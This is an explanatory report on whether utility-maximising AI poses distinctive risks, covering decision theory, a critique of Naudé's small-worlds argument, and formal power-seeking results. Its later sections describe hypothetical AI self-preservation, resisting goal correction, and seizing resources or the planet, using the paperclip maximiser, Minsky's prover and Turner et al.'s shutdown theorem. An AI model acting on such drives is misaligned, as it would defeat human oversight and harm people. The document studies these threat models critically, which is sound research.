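# Whether Narrow Utility-Maximising AI Poses Distinctive Risks of Misalignment and Fast Takeoff

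## What a utility-maximising AI is and why its danger is disputed

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, estimates each outcome's probability under each available action, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists have used this model since the 1940s to describe consumers and firms, and AI researchers adopted it as a standard model of how a rational machine would act. Some AI systems work this way, and people describe many others as if they did.

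Researchers disagree about how dangerous utility maximisers are. Some think they are safe because they can only handle small, fully specified problems. An older view treats them as the clearest case of a machine that could do enormous harm. Others doubt that advanced AI will resemble a maximiser closely enough for either conclusion to apply. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because writers use "maximise" and "narrow" to mean different things.

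### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all the outcomes o, of each outcome's probability given the act times its utility:

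EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes it.

The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose that getting wet has a utility of 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking free and dry 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the maximiser leaves it at home. A designer who gives a machine the right order of preferences and the wrong gaps can still get the wrong action. (Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no decision.)

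In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such numbers exist. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states their theorem with four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
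- Continuity: small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Paris and staying home.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The axioms don't restrict what the agent ranks highly, so an agent that values paperclips can satisfy them as easily as one that values human welfare.

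Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like horse racing, where nobody can work out the odds from a long run of identical trials. He derived the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from the agent's preferences. When an agent would rather win a prize if event E happens than win the same prize if event F happens, the agent counts E as more likely. An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms behaves as though it held a single set of subjective probabilities and maximised expected utility according to them. The theory's assumptions are demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luce and Suppes complained that it requires acts nobody could perform, such as one that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out the human race.

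New information changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of Alice, who wins if a fair die shows three or less. Her chance is 1/2. Then she learns that the number is odd. Of the three odd numbers, 1 and 3 win and 5 loses, so her chance rises to 2/3. In general the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

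P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

For Alice that is (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2), which is again 2/3. Savage meant all this for "small worlds", decision problems whose possibilities the agent can examine in advance. Real machines also have limited time and memory, and a maximiser that has to account for how much of these its own computation uses is called a bounded maximiser.

### Computing, training and describing

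The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a maximiser in the full sense, because its software computes expected utilities. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design. Engineers supply a probability model of where two aircraft may go next, and a utility model that assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. An algorithm then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, through as many as 10 million states, and finds the action with the highest expected utility in each. This took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system takes new sensor readings every second, updates its probabilities for where the aircraft are and how they are moving,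 and looks up what to advise. Anyone who wants to know what ACAS X maximises can read the utility model. FlightGlobal reports that rules adopted by the European Commission in February 2025 admit aircraft carrying a version called ACAS Xa to European airspace.

With a language model, the maximising happens during training. In the first stage, as Levine explains, the model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text. The training procedure minimises a loss, the average "surprise", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. In base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1, and a probability of 1/4 gives a surprise of 2. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs with a number called a reward and strengthens whatever raised the score. In both stages the training procedure is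 an optimiser with an explicit objective, but what the finished model does with a new request is a separate question.

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists loss functions and reward functions as equivalents of utility functions. This is reasonable as a description of training, but not of the trained system. Levine points out that agents trained on a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially in conditions unlike those of training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the ideal policy, which would maximise the reward, from the policy a system actually learns, which may be quite different. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. It does not class a model that has only learned to reproduce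 the distribution of human text as goal-directed, though later training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it so.

Other systems maximise only in the sense that an observer can describe them that way. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an observation, emphasised by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour fits some utility function. If a creature only twitches, we can assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to every other sequence, which makes it a perfect maximiser. This description is true but useless, because nobody can write it down until the twitching is over. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds a similar problem with attempts to define goals from behaviour. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as a mouse doing its best to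 get cheese.

Even if an agent does have goals, a few choices reveal little about them. The walker who takes the umbrella may think rain is likely and moderately dislike getting wet, as in the example above. But a walker who puts the chance of rain at only 0.1 and assigns getting wet a utility of −100 will also take it, because leaving it now scores 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Philosophers have a related worry about the theorems themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from "this agent can be represented as having a utility function" to "this agent has one" the Reality Condition, and considers it controversial.

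So knowing only that an AI system "maximises utility" is of little help in judging its risk. The description identifies the mechanism in ACAS X, but for a language model it is a hypothesis that needs testing, and for the twitching creature it has no content.

### Narrow tasks and single-minded goals

"Narrow" is just as confusing a term, because it can describe a system's task or its goal. A system is narrow in task if it takes a restricted set of inputs and has a restricted set of actions. It is narrow in goal, or single-minded, if one criterion settles everything it does. ACAS X is narrow in task because it can only stay silent or advise a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The most famous imaginary maximiser has a single top goal but a very broad task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003 as a superintelligence that aims to manufacture paperclips and turns first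 the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its task includes mining, engineering, spaceflight and presumably overcoming any opposition. A chat assistant that drafts contracts and debugs software is also broad in task, but it may have no single goal at all.

Arguments that narrow maximisers are safe rely on their small set of actions, while arguments that maximisers are dangerous assume a simple goal and a very large set of actions. Both can be right, since they concern different machines. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard case for catastrophe from AI makes a similar shift, between two kinds of intelligence. Its premise about runaway progress requires general intelligence. Its other premise, the orthogonality thesis, holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and in their reading it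 requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal is given. If so, the two premises do not together support the conclusion. Häggström (2021), a mathematician who has made the standard case himself, agrees that their version captures how many researchers think about the risk, but defends the argument against their criticism.

Systems also move from one category to the other. In 2023 Naudé gave chatbots as an example of narrow AI. By 2026 Levine was describing their successors as agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. In this report those agents are general systems, meaning that they can attempt most kinds of cognitive task, whether or not the chatbots of 2023 were general too.

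### Misalignment, intelligence explosion and fast takeoff

Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intend. It requires no malice. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains, an optimisation process may favour harmful actions because its decision criterion leaves out the harm. If the designers of ACAS X had not penalised alerts, the system would issue one whenever doing so reduced the risk of collision even slightly, and pilots would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

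Many accidents have other causes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The older, rule-based system that ACAS X was designed to replace had instructed one of them to climb, but its pilot descended, as the air traffic controller had ordered, and hit an aircraft whose pilot was obeying the system. Kochenderfer and colleagues blame several failures, among them a design that did not allow for pilots who depart from its instructions. The system had a suitable aim but an incorrect model of how pilots behave. Naudé defines alignment more broadly, as a system doing what it is supposed to do and causing no harm, but suggests calling the problems of narrow AI safety issues rather than alignment issues. Some of the disagreement with other writers is therefore about terminology.

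An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. In a fast, or "hard", takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks. Fast takeoff is a much stronger claim, because an intelligence explosion could take twenty years. Neither implies misalignment, since a well-aligned system might improve itself very quickly. A misaligned system might also do serious damage without improving itself at all. Naudé, however, holds that the alignment problem arises only once AI can recursively improve itself, which it could not do in 2023.

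### Three positions

*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) makes the most direct case for the safety of utility-maximising AI. It argues that AI built on expected-utility theory belongs in small worlds, where the designers have fixed the data, the algorithm and the task. The result is a very smart agent in a very simple situation. As long as that remains so, such systems "pose little threat of misalignment or hard take-off". The paper accepts that there are still challenges in using AI safely, but it regards an AI that remakes the world as science fiction for now.

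People who regard maximisers as distinctively dangerous argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that a machine can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off. Resources and continued operation are therefore instrumental goals, things an agent pursues because they help with something else. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that self-improving systems with utility functions will be subject to "drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition, and creativity". On this view, if the utility function omits something people care about, a capable enough maximiser will sacrifice it, as in Bostrom's exaggerated example of a paperclip factory.

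The remaining position is that advanced AI will be broader and less structured than either of these pictures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports broad agreement that agency involves more than expected-utility maximisation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses maximisers as its model but expresses scepticism about the coherence argument, which claims that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility because those that do not can be exploited. If advanced systems are not maximisers, a proof that maximisers seek power might not apply to them, and neither would the assurance that maximisers stay in small worlds. Such systems could still be dangerous, as the first paper argues about superintelligent agents.

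### The kinds of evidence

Mathematics can establish what follows if a system is a maximiser with a given kind of utility function and given actions, but researchers have to study trained models to find out whether a particular machine meets that description. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites five studies in which language models' choices were consistent with expected-utility maximisation. Such results need careful interpretation, because it is easy to fit a utility function to behaviour after the fact. They are stronger evidence when a function fitted to one set of choices also predicts others, and stronger still when it predicts the model's actions as well as its answers. The paper also warns that, even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising.

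The record of optimising systems in ordinary use helps test the claim that narrow systems are safe, because it shows whether restricting a system's task has kept harm small. Claims about takeoff need different evidence, because the definition of a maximiser does not determine how fast AI can improve AI. That depends on how much of the research AI can do, how much each improvement speeds up the next, and what else limits the work, such as the supply of computing power or the time experiments take.

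## The argument that narrow maximisers are safe because their worlds are small

Naudé's case for the safety of utility-maximising AI depends on Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Savage thought his decision theory suited problems in small worlds but not in large ones. Naudé infers that AI built on the theory can operate only in small worlds. Savage's distinction is sound, but it falls well short of showing that such AI is safe.

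### Savage's two proverbs

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, introduces decision problems with the example of an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The three acts and two possible states of the egg give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs ruined.

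If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, there are four states instead of two. If the cook also considers what to eat if the omelette fails, "break into bowl" becomes several acts, such as breaking the egg and, if the omelette fails, having toast or going to a restaurant. Savage's theory treats a whole chain of decisions this way, as a single choice of a plan that settles every later step in advance.

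Savage's motto for this is "Look before you leap", and the opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, his motto would require a person to choose today a single policy for the rest of their life, specified in every detail and for every way the world might turn out. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. Nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

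For Savage, a small world is something the decision-maker selects from a larger one. To cross bridges when you come to them, he writes, is to tackle fairly simple problems by confining your attention to a world so small that you can look before you leap there. The two proverbs therefore don't label two kinds of situation. Savage could give no rule for selecting the small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

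He could say that a small world is cut from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen needs two states, good and rotten. "The brown egg is rotten" describes that small world completely. In the world of the whole dozen, the same sentence covers 2^11 = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

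Because a small world neglects some distinctions, it can treat something as a certain consequence when it is a gamble in the larger world. Savage illustrates this with a man called Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars. The small world treats all three as certain, even though the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on illness in the family and on inflation.

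This can distort an agent's probabilities without making its choices inconsistent. Suppose that a sunny summer has a probability of 1/2, and that owning the convertible is worth 10 in a sunny summer and 2 in a wet one. A ticket that pays out the convertible only if the summer is sunny is then worth 1/2 × 10 = 5 to Jones, and one that pays out only if it is wet is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1. Anyone who models the convertible as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones thinks a sunny summer is five times as likely as a wet one, and so has a probability of 5/6. Savage used the term pseudo-microcosm for a small world that satisfies the axioms but whose probabilities need not match those of the larger world. He thought people were unlikely to be taken in by a misleading one, but admitted that he could find no usable test for it, which was "ground for caution".

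### Why the axioms need a small world

Binmore, whose reading Naudé follows, turned the proverbs into a definition in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007). You are in a small world if you can always look before you leap, and in a large world if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Another version of the paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, adds that Savage spent the second half of his book on a different set of methods for large worlds, and that people who know of that half usually consider it a failure.

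In his 2017 paper Binmore explains why the restriction is necessary. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with one another, not that its probabilities be accurate. A gambler who feels lucky and overrates one number at roulette can still satisfy them. Consistency is also not always worth having. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, despite knowing that they conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

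On Binmore's reading, consistency is valuable because of the work it takes to achieve it. His decision-maker, Alice, starts with gut feelings and asks what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they fit together. Only then does she have a single set of starting probabilities from which Bayes' rule can recover all the later ones. By that stage, the rule only saves her from having to remember all her conclusions.

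Alice can finish this job only if she can examine every contingency beforehand. If she can't, something may happen that she never considered, and she may have to revise her list of possibilities as well as their probabilities. Binmore gives the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example of such a surprise. He adds that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. After a surprise like this, Alice can no longer work out what it is reasonable to believe from Bayes' rule alone.

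Binmore suggests that Alice keep her old probabilities where she has them and use ranges elsewhere. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion, the probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing white could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Binmore would value a bet on white by taking an average of those two limits. He describes the resulting theory as quite far from expected utility.

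He accepts the use of Savage's theory in game theory, since a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". That fits awkwardly with Savage's remark about chess, but the two can be reconciled. Chess is small in the sense that its rules determine every possible position, but not in the sense that a player could examine them all.

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) give two examples from manufacturing in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?* A company that wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible faces a small world, because it can solve the problem with geometry and safely claim that no other design uses less. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system faces a large world, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for such a claim. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies the same distinction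 to decisions that people make with the help of AI, and holds that expected-utility maximisation applies only to small-world problems. It counts problems with unknown probabilities as small worlds if more information could in principle supply those probabilities.

### Naudé's argument and his qualifications

Naudé made the argument in two discussion papers, in 2022 and 2023, and then with Thomas Gries and Nicola Dimitri in a chapter of a 2024 book from Cambridge University Press. In outline it runs:

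1. Engineers build AI on expected-utility theory.
2. Expected-utility theory works only in small worlds.
3. AI of this kind therefore stays within narrow domains.
4. Its problems are therefore safety issues and not alignment issues, and a hard takeoff is remote.

Naudé bases the first premise mostly on the resemblance between utility functions and the loss and reward functions used in training. He also cites a more striking result by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, who modelled image-recognition networks as utility maximisers that give up some utility to acquire information. Their model predicted the performance of 200 such networks with more than 94 per cent accuracy.

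He gives two reasons for the step to narrow domains. The first is that designers "screen" AI agents by choosing non-human agents and restricting their data and algorithms. The second is that all current AI is Bayesian and therefore of the "look before you leap" type, so it cannot yet leave a problem until it arises, as a human can.

Naudé accepts much of the case for worrying about maximisers. He agrees that any smart AI with a goal-oriented utility function will develop instrumental goals, just as a self-driving car needs to stay in working order to reach its destination. He also accepts that an AI might tamper with its own reward signal or change its utility function, and that a simple utility function may leave out much of what people care about. If self-improving AI arrives before anyone has solved the alignment problem, he says, the resulting superintelligence is highly likely to threaten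 humanity's existence, a claim Bostrom would probably accept.

His reassurance therefore rests on the fact that the AI of the time was narrow, "nowhere near an AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and could not recursively improve itself. The 2022 paper includes a timeline, compiled from other people's forecasts, that places AI designed for self-improvement at around 2050 and a sudden jump in intelligence at around 2061. The paper also includes a warning about such forecasts.

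The wording also became more cautious. In 2022 Naudé wrote that, seen through expected-utility theory, there was "no real alignment problem". By 2023 the claim was only that concerns about alignment may lose some urgency, and the summary of the Naudé chapter keeps the "may". In a post about the book, *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) wrote that nobody knows what AI will evolve into, or when. They also wrote that the book's models show AI will not lead to human extinction. The small-worlds argument can't support that claim, because it concerns the AI that existed when Naudé wrote.

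### Maximising does not imply a narrow task

The first premise is only partly true of language models. Their training maximises an explicit objective, but the trained models need not.

Even if the premise were true without exception, it wouldn't lead to narrowness. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI maximises its expected total reward over its lifetime, and its starting probabilities cover such a wide range of environments that it can take on essentially any task. Nobody can build AIXI exactly, because it would need unlimited computation, but it is an expected-utility maximiser in the strictest sense and it is not narrow. Naudé himself quotes Hutter's claim that every task requiring intelligence can be formulated as maximising some expected utility. If Hutter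 is right, basing a machine on the theory doesn't restrict what the machine is for.

### A small model still acts in the large world

The argument's most serious error is in the step from the second premise to the third. Savage restricted where his axioms are justified, but that doesn't restrict where a machine can act. Binmore compares the axioms to Euclid's geometry, which works well over short distances and fails over long ones because the earth is round. A navigator who assumes the earth is flat can still make a long voyage, but will arrive in the wrong place.

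ACAS X already works like this. Before a flight begins, it has an answer for every state in its model, but the model omits much of the weather, radio traffic and human error that the aircraft then encounters. Crews and passengers bear the real-world consequences, however small the model is.

Binmore, reviewing experiments on human subjects, concluded that expected-utility theory predicts behaviour reasonably well only when the problem is small and the subjects pass some test of rationality. Naudé's point about screening is therefore not enough, because choosing machines instead of people may help meet the second condition but doesn't make the problem smaller.

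Narrow skill also does not confine a system to its own domain. To support his claim, Naudé quotes an economist, Wagner, who wrote that narrow systems "might not behave rationally beyond their dedicated domain". That sounds more like a hazard than a safeguard. Naudé also describes an experiment in which Kuriksha trained simulated agents to divide their income between saving and spending. Agents that had learned to save well in a poor environment kept saving when Kuriksha moved them to a rich one, but they did it badly, and the same happened to agents moved from rich to poor.

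The claim that AI always looks before it leaps was doubtful too, and recent evidence has weakened it further. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied agents built on language models, which people increasingly use for long tasks whose consequences may be irreversible. At each step the agents could either act or first try the action in a simulator. Many often acted without using the simulator, even when it would have improved their foresight. The other half of the claim, that AI cannot cross a bridge when it comes to it, holds for the textbook agent, which updates its beliefs within a fixed model of the world. But real agents, as Levine remarks, can also learn by revising the model. And on Savage's account, crossing a bridge when you come to it means confining your attention to a small problem, which a narrow system does all the time.

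### Chatbots were a poor example

Naudé gave chatbots and search engines as examples of AI in small worlds. In fairness to him, the 2022 paper is dated the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and earlier chatbots often did little more than answer questions about deliveries or bank accounts. But the 2023 paper kept the example.

A general chatbot fails Binmore's test. Its designers can list the symbols a user might type, just as the rules of chess determine the possible positions, but they can't examine in advance what users will ask for or do with the answers. The agents of 2026 are even further from passing, since they encounter websites and files they never saw in training and change some of them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that as agents move out of the laboratory, people can no longer specify exactly what they want, and the risk of misbehaviour rises.

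A defender of Naudé could reply that such agents are not really expected-utility maximisers, so the argument does not apply to them. That may be correct, but then the argument covers only systems such as route planners and collision-avoidance software, and gives no reason to think that the systems that worry people most are safe.

### A route planner that leaves out bystanders

Even a maximiser whose world is small can cause harm. Suppose a delivery company uses a program to choose between two routes. Route A earns 100 and causes harm worth 5 to people along the road, through noise, fumes and risk of injury. Route B earns 104 and causes harm worth 40. The program's model includes travel times, fuel and delivery fees but not bystanders, so it would choose Route B.

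| Route | Earnings | Cost to bystanders | Earnings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| B | 104 | 40 | 64 |

The program compares 104 with 100 and picks B. The company gains 4 and the bystanders lose an extra 35. This happens because the model has neglected a distinction, in Savage's terms, and not because of malice or an arithmetic error. "The van takes route B and arrives on time" covers both a morning when the street is empty and a morning when children are walking to school, much as "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the dozen. The program doesn't distinguish the two mornings, so it can't rank one above the other.

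Naudé's papers contain the formula that would correct the choice. Before he reaches small worlds, he remarks that the ordinary maximiser's calculation assumes nobody else is affected, and he subtracts a term C for the costs that fall on others. The agent then picks the option L* given by

L* = argmax E[U(L) − C(L)]

where argmax stands for the option L that makes the expression after it largest. With C included, the program picks A, by 95 to 64. The bystanders need not even count in full. If the program subtracts only a fraction w of their losses, it prefers A whenever 100 − 5w is greater than 104 − 40w, which happens once w exceeds 4/35, or about 0.11. Most of the damage comes from leaving them out altogether.

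Naudé calls unintended consequences "a formidable problem", and the example suggests why. To fill in C, somebody has to know who will be affected and by how much, and the small world leaves out that information. The program's choices are already consistent, so it can't discover the omission by checking them for consistency, and someone has to look at what happens on the street instead.

A larger model would not be enough by itself. A program that predicted the harm to bystanders perfectly would still choose B if it gave that harm no weight. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* observes that language models give agents an enormous amount of built-in knowledge, but that this does not solve the problem of value alignment. A program could also give bystanders full weight but wrongly estimate the harm from route B as 5. It would then score B at 99 and A at 95. The van would go down the same street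 in both cases, so people who see only the van can't tell which mistake the designers made.

### Safety issue or alignment issue

Naudé would classify the route planner as a safety problem rather than an alignment problem, but his own definition of alignment rules out harm, and the planner does harm. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* defines the value alignment problem as the difference between people's true preferences and the objectives they specify. The planner is a clear example of that problem if the company would have wanted the bystanders spared.

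If the company knew about the bystanders and preferred the extra 4, there is no such difference. The program does what its owners intend, and the harm is what economists call an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction. Laws and regulators deal with externalities. The software and the 35 are the same in both cases, so whether this is misalignment depends on what the company wanted, not on the size of the program's world.

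A program with the right values and a wrong estimate is harder to classify. Many people would call the wrong estimate an ordinary error. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that "world model alignment" should count as a core dimension of AI alignment, and that researchers have largely overlooked it in favour of values. The paper is about future general systems that may model the world in non-human ways. On its view, what a model omits or gets wrong is itself an alignment issue.

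It is reasonable for Naudé to want different labels for problems with different remedies. The literature he is answering often uses "alignment" for machines that might resist correction, whereas a faulty route planner needs better testing, not a theory of superintelligence. But the label can't serve as evidence about narrow AI. If "alignment" means a problem that only self-improving AI can have, then narrow AI has no alignment problem by definition, however it behaves.

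### What a short list of actions does achieve

A better argument is similar to Naudé's. If the route planner can only answer "A" or "B", the bystanders can't lose more than 40 on any trip, however badly its designers chose the utility function and however well it maximises. In general, the harm from one decision can't exceed the harm done by the worst action available. The planner also can't achieve instrumental goals. More money or computing power might help it raise its earnings, but neither answer gets it any. Limiting the available actions therefore gives real protection, which is why an engineer can reasonably be relaxed about a program that designs soup tins.

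The protection comes from the list of actions available to the planner, not from expected-utility theory, so it would hold equally for a planner that chose by tossing a coin. It disappears if somebody lengthens the list, for instance by allowing the planner to book its own vehicles or negotiate with suppliers, even if its utility function stays the same.

The limit applies to each decision, and software makes many decisions. Over a million trips, a planner that always picks B earns the company 4 million more than one that always picks A, and costs bystanders 35 million more. The number of actions is also a poor guide to their effects. A controller that can only open or close the gates of a dam has two actions, and one of them could flood a town. A chatbot has, in a sense, only one kind of action, producing text, but the text may be medical advice or a program that the user then runs. To judge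 whether a system is confined, one has to follow its outputs to the people and machines that act on them.

### Narrow AI and hard takeoff

The last part of Naudé's conclusion, that a hard takeoff is remote, depends very little on the claim that narrow maximisers' worlds are small. His 2022 timeline divides AI into narrow, young and mature, and the narrow era ends as soon as a system can recursively improve itself. By that definition, narrow AI can't take off, because a system that began to do so would no longer be narrow. But the definition doesn't show how soon a system might become able to recursively improve itself.

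The argument relies more on the factual claim that AI could not yet improve itself, although the papers are not quite consistent about this. Naudé follows Omohundro in calling deep-learning systems self-improving because they find and correct their own errors, and infers that AI "may become recursively self-improving". A little later he says that AI cannot do this at present. Presumably he means that getting better at a task is different from designing a better learner, which is a fair distinction. But "at present" meant 2022 and 2023, and AI systems now do part of the work of AI research.

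Some of that work takes place in small worlds. Making code run faster without changing its output is close to the soup-tin problem, since tests can check the output and a clock can measure the gain. A system restricted to such tasks could speed up AI development without facing a large world, while someone else decided which tasks were worth setting.

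## Formal results on power-seeking and badly specified goals

People who think maximisers are distinctively dangerous usually imagine a machine that can acquire money or computing power, unlike a route planner that can only answer "A" or "B". They argue that such a machine would seek power whatever its goal, and that even a small mistake in the goal could end in disaster. Mathematicians and philosophers have turned both arguments into theorems, which rest on assumptions about what the goal covers, how far ahead the machine plans, which actions it has and where its goal came from. Most narrow systems don't satisfy the assumptions behind the power-seeking theorems, but many satisfy enough of the assumptions behind the theorems on badly specified goals to do harm.

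### Drives and paperclips

All four of Omohundro's drives would help Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which can make more paperclips if it wastes less steel, stays switched on, acquires more steel and invents better methods. The same drives would help a machine that calculates digits of π, so Omohundro expected machines to develop them even if nobody designed them in.

By 2014 Bostrom's own list had five items: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine has a reason to survive because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A paperclip maximiser would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, including an engineer who wants to correct a mistake. Humans might also interfere with such a machine, and their bodies contain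 matter it could use. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to do so.

These stories run together three claims, which the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
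- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that even a person without scruples can have reason not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

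Bostrom chose the paperclip maximiser because it has no scruples, but this makes the conclusion depend on the agent's goal. Thorstad's last claim holds only if an agent cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs the loss. A machine that slightly overvalues green tea, for example, is misaligned but has no reason to disempower people.

### Why more goals favour the branch with more options

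Suppose a machine can either switch off or stay on. If it switches off, that is the end. If it stays on, it then chooses between three final outcomes, A, B and C. Its goal gives the four possible endings the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, but we don't know which ending gets which number. Here are four of the possibilities:

| Off | A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Switch off |
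| 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Stay on |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Stay on |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign the numbers. "Off" gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the other endings gets it in the remaining 18, so three quarters of these goals favour staying on. If staying on led to 99 endings instead of three, the share would be 99 per cent. None of these goals includes a wish to survive. Most favour staying on because the branch with more endings is more likely to contain the best one.

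However, a penalty for staying on can eliminate this majority. If staying on reduces utility by 5 units, for instance because it involves a fight with the engineers, it is still the better choice under only 12 of the 24 goals. If the penalty is 8 units, that number falls to six. Three quarters of the goals can be treated as a probability of three quarters only if the machine's designers are equally likely to give it any of the 24 goals.

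### Optimal policies and shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds a general theory on this kind of counting. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, knows which one, and takes an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full value, so an agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step, while one with γ near 1 cares about the distant future.

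Their measure of a state's power is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can get from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With three places, the power is 3/4.

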